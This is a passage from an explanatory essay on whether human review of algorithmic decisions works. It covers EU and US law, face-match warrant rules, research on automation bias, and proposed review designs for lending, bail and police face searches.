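Laux and Ruschemeier believe Article 14 is the first provision of EU law to name a cognitive bias, but they doubt that it places the duty on the right organisation. The provider controls the screen and the instructions, while the deployer controls the workload, the training and the working environment, all of which affect whether reviewers defer to the machine. Article 26 doesn't mention automation bias, but they argue that courts should read it together with Article 14 and hold deployers responsible too.

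A regulator would also find a breach hard to prove. Awareness is a state of mind, and a provider might claim that a warning in the manual was enough. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that Article 14 requires oversight to be effective, so a provider should have to find out whether its warnings work. But a legal case usually concerns one decision or a few, and a single wrong approval cannot show that the reviewer was biased. Repeating the review as an experiment would be expensive.

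Often nobody knows the right answer either. Laux and Ruschemeier discuss a hiring tool whose provider promises that the selection rate for women will be at least 80% of the rate for men. If the tool selects three of ten women and four of ten men, the ratio is 75%. A reviewer who accepts this selection may have deferred to the tool, or she may have looked at the candidates and judged the selection fair. Discrimination law sets no fixed percentage that would settle the matter.

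They conclude that the most practical evidence is an expert's opinion on the conditions of review. A psychologist, for instance, could examine the instructions and time stamps and judge whether anyone could have paid proper attention. This would work well against the officer with 200 files a day, but less well against a lender whose reviewers spend ten minutes on each file and still follow the score too readily.

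A duty to make reviewers aware of automation bias may also be the wrong duty. In Skitka's flight simulator, training about automation bias reduced one kind of error but not the other. Laux and Ruschemeier warn that providers might also protect themselves by making reviewers so suspicious that they reject correct outputs. They want the technical standards that will accompany the Act to refer to current research on how people work with AI, including research on other biases. This would let the requirements change with the evidence, but it would give lenders little certainty about what to do now.

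### American lenders must give reasons

US federal law gives borrowers no general right to human review. Instead, the Equal Credit Opportunity Act entitles a refused applicant to a statement of specific reasons, whether a person or a model made the decision. A lender therefore cannot avoid this duty by adding a human reviewer, though it might in Europe.

Regulation B, which implements the Act, generally gives the lender 30 days after a completed application to tell the applicant its decision. If the lender refuses, it must give the principal reasons or tell her that she can ask for them. A statement that she failed to reach a qualifying score or did not meet internal standards is not enough. The official commentary adds that the lender must disclose the actual reason even if its connection with repayment is unclear. If the age of the car she wanted to buy lowered her score in a model, the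 lender has to say so, but it does not have to explain why an older car counted against her.

If a lender first scores an application and then passes it to an officer, the reasons it gives for a refusal must come from the stage that led to the refusal. An applicant who passed the model but failed the officer's review must get the officer's reasons. This discourages lenders from presenting a human judgement as the result of a neutral calculation, or the reverse.

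An applicant can use the reasons in the letter to dispute a wrong entry with the credit bureau, although the factors listed depend partly on how the lender calculates them.

In a 2022 circular, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said that lenders cannot excuse themselves by saying that their model is too complicated to understand. In a 2023 circular, it added that lenders may not tick the nearest reason on a sample form if the real reason for their decision was something else.

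Lenders can rely less on such guidance now. In May 2025 the Bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents and said it would issue guidance only where it was necessary and would reduce compliance burdens. Lenders must still give specific reasons, whether or not the Bureau still holds its reading of the law, because the statute and Regulation B require them.

### Face matches and warrants in American states

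Criminal suspects have no equivalent federal statute. Wisconsin's highest court allowed judges to use a secret risk score in the Loomis case as long as they received written cautions, and the federal judge in Osorio v. Kilmer has so far ruled only that a claim about an uncorroborated match can proceed. Some states have passed rules of their own on face matches:

- In Washington, police may not use a match as the sole basis for probable cause, the level of suspicion needed for an arrest. They can combine it with other lawfully obtained evidence.
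- In Maryland, a match can support probable cause only alongside additional evidence that police obtained independently.
- In Virginia, police may not include a match in a warrant application to establish probable cause.

Washington's rule would not clearly have protected Robert Dillon, because police had both the match and a witness who picked him from a line-up. Maryland's rule suits his situation better, because a court there could hold that the witness's choice was not independent of the search, but only if it knew how the police had found him.

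Virginia's rule prevents a judge from being impressed by a figure such as "93% match". It could also make a weak case look stronger. An officer could use the search to find a suspect, show his photograph to a witness, and tell the judge only about the witness. The judge would then have no reason to question how the officer found the suspect.

Washington also requires "meaningful human review" when government agencies use face recognition for decisions with significant effects. Its definition demands only that reviewers have training and the authority to alter the decision. The main definitions differ considerably:

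| Rule | What the reviewer must have | Must she consider the case afresh? |
|---|---|---|
| EU data protection guidelines (2018) | Authority, competence, all relevant data | Yes, with real influence on the result |
| AI Act, Articles 14 and 26 | Competence, training, authority, support, an understanding of the system | No, but she must be able to reject the output |
| UK Act (2025) | Not specified | Her involvement must be "meaningful" |
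| Washington's face recognition law | Training and authority | No |

None of these texts mentions how long a review should take. A trained official in Washington with full authority could approve every match after a glance and still satisfy the definition.

### Green's objection and Elish's crumple zone

Ben Green thinks stricter definitions would not solve the problem. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), the source of the survey of 41 policies, he argues that governments permit risky tools on the condition that people oversee them. Research suggests that people cannot reliably do what these policies expect, so the tools keep doing harm. Green argues that the promise of oversight legitimises flawed tools by making them look safe enough to adopt, and lets agencies and suppliers pass responsibility to frontline staff.

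The Home Office's conduct fits this account because it pointed to officers' checks while police kept using face search software that it knew made more errors for some groups.

Reviewers may not correct a tool's unfairness even when lawmakers count on them to. EDPS reports an experiment by the European Commission's research centre in which 1,400 professionals made hiring and lending decisions. Some received recommendations from a system designed to reduce bias, and others from a system that wasn't designed to do so. The professionals were no more inclined to follow the fair recommendations than the unfair ones, and they tended to put their company's interests ahead of fairness.

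Green's argument is strongest where nobody has tested the reviewers. The child welfare workers in Pennsylvania narrowed the racial gap that the algorithm alone would have produced, so his argument doesn't show that oversight always fails. His claim about legitimacy also depends on whether an agency would have bought the same tool without any reviewer. If it would have, the oversight rule did not cause the harm, though it may have made the purchase easier to defend.

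In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), Madeleine Elish argues that the nearest human operator, such as a reviewer, can take the blame for a system's failure even if they had little control over it. She compares this to a car's crumple zone, which absorbs the force of a collision to protect the people inside, except that the operator protects the technology and the company behind it.

One of her examples is the Air France crash of 2009, in which the autopilot disconnected and the crew suddenly had to fly the aircraft themselves. EDPS quotes her as saying that people "do not do well" when they must jump into an emergency at the last minute. In a later case, an Uber test car killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. Investigators found that the safety driver had been watching a television programme on her phone and that Uber had not done enough to make sure she was supervising the car. Prosecutors charged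 the driver but not the company.

Elish's point does not excuse every reviewer. A judge who has a few minutes and a secret score has little control over the result, but the detective in Dillon's case had months and could have asked for the restaurant's order records. A fair rule would hold reviewers responsible for the checks they could have made, and their employer responsible when it made those checks impossible.

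### What review offers besides catching errors

Green objects to relying on human review to filter out errors. People may also want a human involved so that someone will hear them, answer for the decision and be able to change it. Someone who is denied a loan may accept the result more readily after explaining her circumstances to an officer, even if the answer stays the same.

A hearing can also improve accuracy. Most reviewers in the experiments had little or no information beyond what the machine had. An applicant who contests a refusal can tell the officer that she starts a better-paid job next month or that the unpaid loan belongs to someone else. The officer then has a reason to distrust that particular output, rather than having to guess which of 200 outputs is wrong.

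A hearing helps only people who know about the decision and have the confidence and time to challenge it. The officer must also have the authority to change the decision. If she listens but then explains that she can't override the computer, the applicant has not had an appeal. In a police search, the suspect usually gets a hearing only after the arrest.

Lawmakers can also change who has to prove that review works. Green proposes that agencies should have to justify using an algorithm at all, provide evidence that their staff can oversee it, and submit both to public scrutiny before they start using it. An agency would then have to test its reviewers on cases with known answers before it could present them as a safeguard. In bail and lending, where it often stays unknown whether a refusal was right, even a well-run test would leave some doubt about the reviewers. Lawmakers would have to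 decide whether the agency or the people it judges should bear the risk that review doesn't work.

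## Review procedures that keep human judgement independent

An agency that had to prove its reviewers catch errors would probably first have to change how those reviewers work. Most reviewers see the machine's answer and then decide whether to accept it. Researchers have tested a few other arrangements, and regulators recommend several more that have little supporting evidence.

### Deciding before seeing the advice

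Psychologists use the term "cognitive forcing function" for a step that interrupts a quick judgement and makes a person reason. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) lists examples such as checklists and a rule that someone must consider an alternative before accepting a diagnosis. A reviewer might have to decide before seeing the machine's advice, or might see it only on request. Either step is meant to make the reviewer judge independently, as premise 2 of the review argument assumes.

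Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos (2021), in *To Trust or to Think*, tested several such steps on people making choices about nutrition. The steps reduced over-reliance significantly compared with simply showing the AI's recommendation and an explanation, though they mainly helped people who enjoy effortful thinking. People's trust and preferences did not match their performance, and they often found the most effective steps frustrating or cumbersome. A bank that lets its loan officers choose their preferred screen may therefore get the one that lets the most errors through.

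*AI-augmented decision-making in face matching* (Kokje, Lermer and colleagues, 2026) compared advice shown at once with advice shown later. Participants in Germany judged pairs of faces with help from a system that was right 92.5% of the time. In the first experiment, 80 people could press a key to see the system's answer, and did so for 27% of the pairs. They tended to ask when they were unsure and then follow the answer, whether it was right or wrong. When they didn't ask, they avoided the system's mistakes but made more of their own, so overall accuracy hardly changed.

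In the last experiment, 86 people gave an answer first and saw the system's answer only if it contradicted theirs. They could then change their minds. The published percentages work out as follows for every 1,000 pairs:

| | Advice shown at once | Person decides first |
|---|---|---|
| Right outputs rejected | 56 | 40 |
| Wrong outputs the person agreed with | 21 | 28 |
| Total errors | 77 | 68 |

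The system alone would have made 75 errors. The difference between 77 and 68 was not statistically significant, and people who decided first agreed with more of the system's mistakes. In 19 of those 28 cases, the person had independently made the same mistake as the system, so no disagreement prompted a second look. Deciding first can stop the system from influencing the reviewer, but it can't help when both misjudge the same face.

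People also defended their first answers. They kept 84% of their correct answers when the system contradicted them, and 41% of their wrong answers when the system corrected them. Kokje and colleagues suggest delaying advice in high-risk settings such as passport control, where too much scepticism does less harm than too little.

Asking for a prior decision means the reviewer has to do the whole job unaided before the machine contributes anything. But the EDPS points out that it also makes automation bias easier to detect, because an employer can count how often the reviewer abandons her own answer.

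### Combining separate judgements

Reviewers who receive advice are bad at judging whether it is right. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) tested a rule that avoids this task. A person and an AI each decide without seeing the other's answer. If they agree, that answer stands; otherwise, a second person, who also hasn't seen the AI's answer, breaks the tie.

The researchers applied the rule to ten existing datasets containing about 41,800 judgements by 1,229 people. In all ten, it was more accurate than giving people the AI's advice, by an average of 4.45 percentage points. The gain was 5.8 points for predictions of whether real offenders in Pennsylvania would be rearrested, and almost nothing for beer reviews.

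If each person is right with probability h, the AI is right with probability a, and their errors are unrelated, the rule is right with probability

ha + h²(1 − a) + h(1 − h)a

The first term covers cases where the first person and the AI are both right. The second and third cover cases where only the first person or only the AI is right, respectively, and the tie-breaker sides with whichever is right. With h = 0.8 and a = 0.9, the result is 92.8%, higher than the accuracy of either the first person or the AI alone.

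Under this formula, the rule beats the AI alone only when [h/(1 − h)]² > a/(1 − a). People working unaided must be right at least 77% of the time if the AI is right 92% of the time, and about 91% of the time if the AI is right 99% of the time. With the figures from Hua and colleagues' face-matching test, the formula gives the rule an accuracy of about 84%, above the 79% people reached with advice but well below the system's 92%.

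In practice, cases that mislead the AI often mislead people too. When the AI wrongly contradicted the first person, the tie-breaker rejected its answer only 47% of the time, while people who received the AI's answer as advice kept their own right answer 80% of the time. The tie-breaker rule still performed better overall because the AI was right 77% of the time. When the AI correctly contradicted the first person, tie-breakers chose its answer 71% of the time, while people who received it as advice switched only 34% of the time.

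Per 100 cases, the rule prevented roughly eight errors when the AI was right and added about three when it was wrong. On these figures, ordinary advice is better if accepting a wrong output does more than about three times as much harm as rejecting a right one. The rule also did worse than some forms of explained advice on fake hotel reviews, which people could spot only 51% of the time.

A second person had to step in for 20% to 49% of cases, depending on the dataset. Berger and colleagues suggest saving the best reviewers for this role, since a weak tie-breaker left people worse off than advice did. In a real office, the tie-breaker would also know that every case she received was disputed, and the re-analysis couldn't test whether knowing this would change how she judged them.

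### Choosing the reviewers

Some people do much better than average when working with a machine, so an employer could try to hire them. In *Trust in automation and the accuracy of human–algorithm teams*, Carragher, Sturman and Hancock (2024) asked 160 Americans to judge 40 pairs of faces unaided and another 40 with a simulated system that was right 95% of the time. Average accuracy rose from 82.2% unaided to 91.3% with the system. Fifteen people got every aided pair right, which fully satisfies premises 1 and 4.

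Those 15 would be hard to pick out in advance. They had averaged 86.2% without help, close to the 85.1% averaged by people who scored exactly 95% with help. The three participants who scored perfectly alone made one, two and three errors with the system. Confidence would not identify them either, since it was not significantly related to accuracy.

People who trusted the system tended to be more accurate when using it, but choosing reviewers for trust could mean that fewer of its errors are caught. Those who trusted it gave the right answer on an average of 1.06 of its two errors, compared with 1.33 for those who didn't. They scored well mostly because they accepted its right answers, which would have stood without a reviewer.

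Luck may explain some of the perfect scores, because each person saw only two system errors. Someone who catches 55% of errors has a 30% chance of catching both. An employer would need a test with dozens of errors, repeated on another day, to tell a good reviewer from a lucky one. Carragher and colleagues want more research before anyone uses their findings for selection. An unaided skills test could still screen out weak candidates, since the people who scored below 95% with help averaged only 79.2% alone.

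### Referring only the uncertain cases

An organisation can also let the model decide clear cases and send the rest to a person. This gives the reviewer more time for each case, which helps with premise 3. It also makes premise 4 easier to meet, because the model errs more often on the cases she sees.

Suppose a model gets 920 of 1,000 cases right. It makes 60 errors on the 200 cases near the threshold and 20 on the other 800. A reviewer who sees only the 200 must be at least about 2.3 times as likely to overrule a wrong output as a right one (140/60) to avoid increasing the total number of errors. A reviewer who sees all 1,000 must be at least 11.5 times as likely (920/80). However, if only the 200 are reviewed, nobody checks the clear cases, and their 20 errors remain.

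Those 20 may include the errors a person could most easily have caught. If a stranger's unpaid loan appears in an applicant's file, the model may give a wrong answer with high confidence. EDPS warns that systems often can't assess the limits of their own competence, and suggests referring cases for other reasons too, such as a conflict between recorded and declared income in a welfare claim. Referral by score is a poor idea for face searches because an innocent lookalike can score very high.

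### Planted errors, warnings and second reviewers

Airport security software inserts images of weapons into X-ray scans of bags at unpredictable moments and immediately tells the operator whether she caught them. EDPS recommends this technique, called Threat Image Projection, to keep people attentive when real failures are rare. A lender could do the same by adding invented files with known errors to a loan officer's queue and blocking the decisions on them before they take effect.

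Planted errors would test premise 1 directly, which few other procedures do. But an officer who catches 12 of 20 planted errors could have a true detection rate from about 36% to 81%, so the lender would need to plant many more to compare individuals. It would also have to include files with correct outputs, or an officer could get a perfect score by overruling everything. Invented errors may be easier to spot than real ones, and reviewing them takes up working time. EDPS gives no figures for how much the technique improves the review of decisions about people.

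The EDPS cites research in which showing operators a system's failures during training reduced automation bias. In Skitka's flight-simulator study, however, training reduced only one of the two kinds of error. A list of the facts that a credit model does not receive would probably help a loan officer more than a general warning to be sceptical.

Adding a second reviewer, as the AI Act requires for some face matches, works best if the two can't see each other's answers. If each independently misses 40% of errors, both will miss only 16%. If the second reviewer only confirms the first one's answer, the pair will still miss 40%. EDPS describes both arrangements and says that having reviewers work in parallel reduces bias from the first judgement, but it doesn't report a trial. Howard and colleagues' results for labels from people support the concern about this bias. The organisation also needs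 a rule for disagreements. If either reviewer alone can overrule the machine, two people who each wrongly overrule 5% of correct outputs will together overrule nearly 10%.

### Auditing accepted cases

Many organisations examine overrides and ignore the cases in which the reviewer agreed with the machine. An auditor who reads only the overrides can find correct outputs that the reviewer wrongly changed, but not incorrect outputs that the reviewer accepted. Testing premise 4 requires a random sample of both overrides and agreements.

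The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS) notes that reviewing a sample of decisions usually happens after they are made, when the harm may already have occurred, and doesn't help people outside the sample. It recommends larger samples for high-risk and low-confidence cases. Sampling also can't reveal an error if nobody ever learns the right answer. When a lender refuses a loan, for example, nobody finds out whether the applicant would have repaid it.

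A lender could find out whether refused applicants would have repaid by approving a few of them at random. Suppose a repaid loan earns £1,000, a default loses £9,000, and these applicants each have a 15% chance of default. The lender would lose an average of £500 per loan (0.85 × £1,000 − 0.15 × £9,000), or £50,000 for 100 test loans. Some borrowers would also have debts they couldn't repay, so the lender should keep the test small and limit it to applicants close to the approval threshold. A court can't ethically release dangerous people at random, so it has to rely on comparisons between strict and lenient judges.

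### A design for a credit decline

Nobody has tested this design, or the two that follow, as a whole. They combine measures supported by some evidence with others that are only sensible guesses.

Suppose a lender's model declines 1,000 applicants a month, 200 of them close to the threshold. An officer reviews the 200 without seeing the grade or the word "decline":

1. She checks the entries against the payslips and bank statements. If something is wrong, she corrects it and runs the model again.
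2. She looks for documented facts that the model didn't use, such as a signed contract for a better-paid job, and records whether she would approve the loan.
3. She then sees the model's answer. If she would approve because of a documented fact, a second officer reads the file without knowing either answer and breaks the tie. Otherwise the decline stands.

Under this procedure, the officer checks facts, which she can do better than the model, and the model does most of the forecasting. It also prevents her from approving people just because she likes them. At 20 minutes a file, the first readings take about 67 hours a month, while reading all 1,000 files would take 333. The other 800 applicants receive specific reasons and an easy way to contest them, and an officer has to read every challenge. In Europe the lender would also need a legal basis for automating those 800 decisions.

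### A design for a risk score

In a bail case, the clerk could hold back the risk score until the judge has read the police account and heard from the lawyers. The judge would note her provisional decision and reasons, then see the score and a list of the facts behind it. If she disagreed with the score's recommendation, she would have to name a relevant fact that the score left out or a lawful aim other than preventing misconduct. The list would also stop her from counting a clean criminal record twice, as the judge near Seville may have done.

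A majority vote with an algorithm doesn't suit a court, because the law makes the judge responsible. But a second judge could take a fresh look at cases where the first wants to detain someone the tool would release. In the city that Angelova and colleagues studied, these would have been about 10% of all cases (12% of the 84% where the tool recommended release). The court could also tell its judges which facts predicted misconduct in past cases and which, such as having no telephone number, predicted little.

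Hearings that last less than five minutes leave little time for any of these steps. A court that can't spare more time could at least reserve the full procedure for defendants who might be detained, since they have the most to lose from a mistake.

### A design for a face-search candidate

Before running a face recognition search, police should write down what they know about the culprit, including marks on his face, where he was and whether witnesses had seen him before. They should use the best image available and abandon the search if it shows too little of the face. Two operators would then separately compare the candidates with the image, without seeing the system's scores, and both could answer "none of them". To measure how often they pick an innocent person, their supervisor could plant candidate lists from which she had removed the right face.

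Even if both operators choose the same man, their agreement adds little, because the software picked every candidate for his resemblance to the culprit. The investigator should treat the name as she would an anonymous tip and look for evidence that did not come from the search, such as the restaurant's order records and older footage of a regular customer in Robert Dillon's case. A line-up built around the candidate would not be independent of the search.

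To raise a candidate's chance of being the culprit from the 4% in the illustrative search to 95%, police would need evidence more than 400 times as likely if he were guilty as if he were innocent. A payment made in his name at the right minute might be that strong, but another person's opinion that he looks like the man in the picture would not be. Police applying for a warrant should tell the judge how they found the suspect, how many other candidates there were, and which checks failed to support the match.

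### When careful review isn't worth it

Organisations buy these tools largely to save time, and careful review uses up much of the time saved. The loan officer who spent about two minutes on each of her 200 files would review only 21 a day at 20 minutes each. If she has to reach her own decision on every case first, the model saves no labour, and the lender is paying only for whatever accuracy it adds.

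That may be a good reason to review fewer cases, but it doesn't justify two-minute reviews of all of them. Hurried reviews cost money, catch few errors and can make a poor decision look properly checked. If tests show that reviewers make a model's decisions worse, the organisation should consider taking reviewers off routine cases and spending the savings on appeals.

Full automation with appeal suits decisions that are small and easy to reverse, such as a refusal of a €10-a-month phone contract. The person affected must know that the decision was automated, and must be able to see the facts it was based on and reach someone with the power to change it. The organisation still has to audit a random sample of cases, because many people with good grounds to appeal never will.

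An appeal is a poor remedy when the harm happens before it can be heard. A man whom police arrest on a false match has already spent a night in a cell by the time he gets a hearing, and a woman whose risk of being attacked is rated too low may die before she can contest the rating. In such cases, the organisation should use the tool only if reviewers have shown that they catch its errors, or if independent evidence can confirm the result before anyone acts on it.

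If neither is possible, the choice is between the tool and whatever people would do without it, which may also be bad. An untrained officer working alone may judge the danger a woman faces less accurately than VioGén does, so abandoning the score could lead to deaths. A face search on a dark, blurred still is easier to give up. Police should not run one if they have no prospect of finding other evidence, because it can only give them the names of people who look like the culprit.
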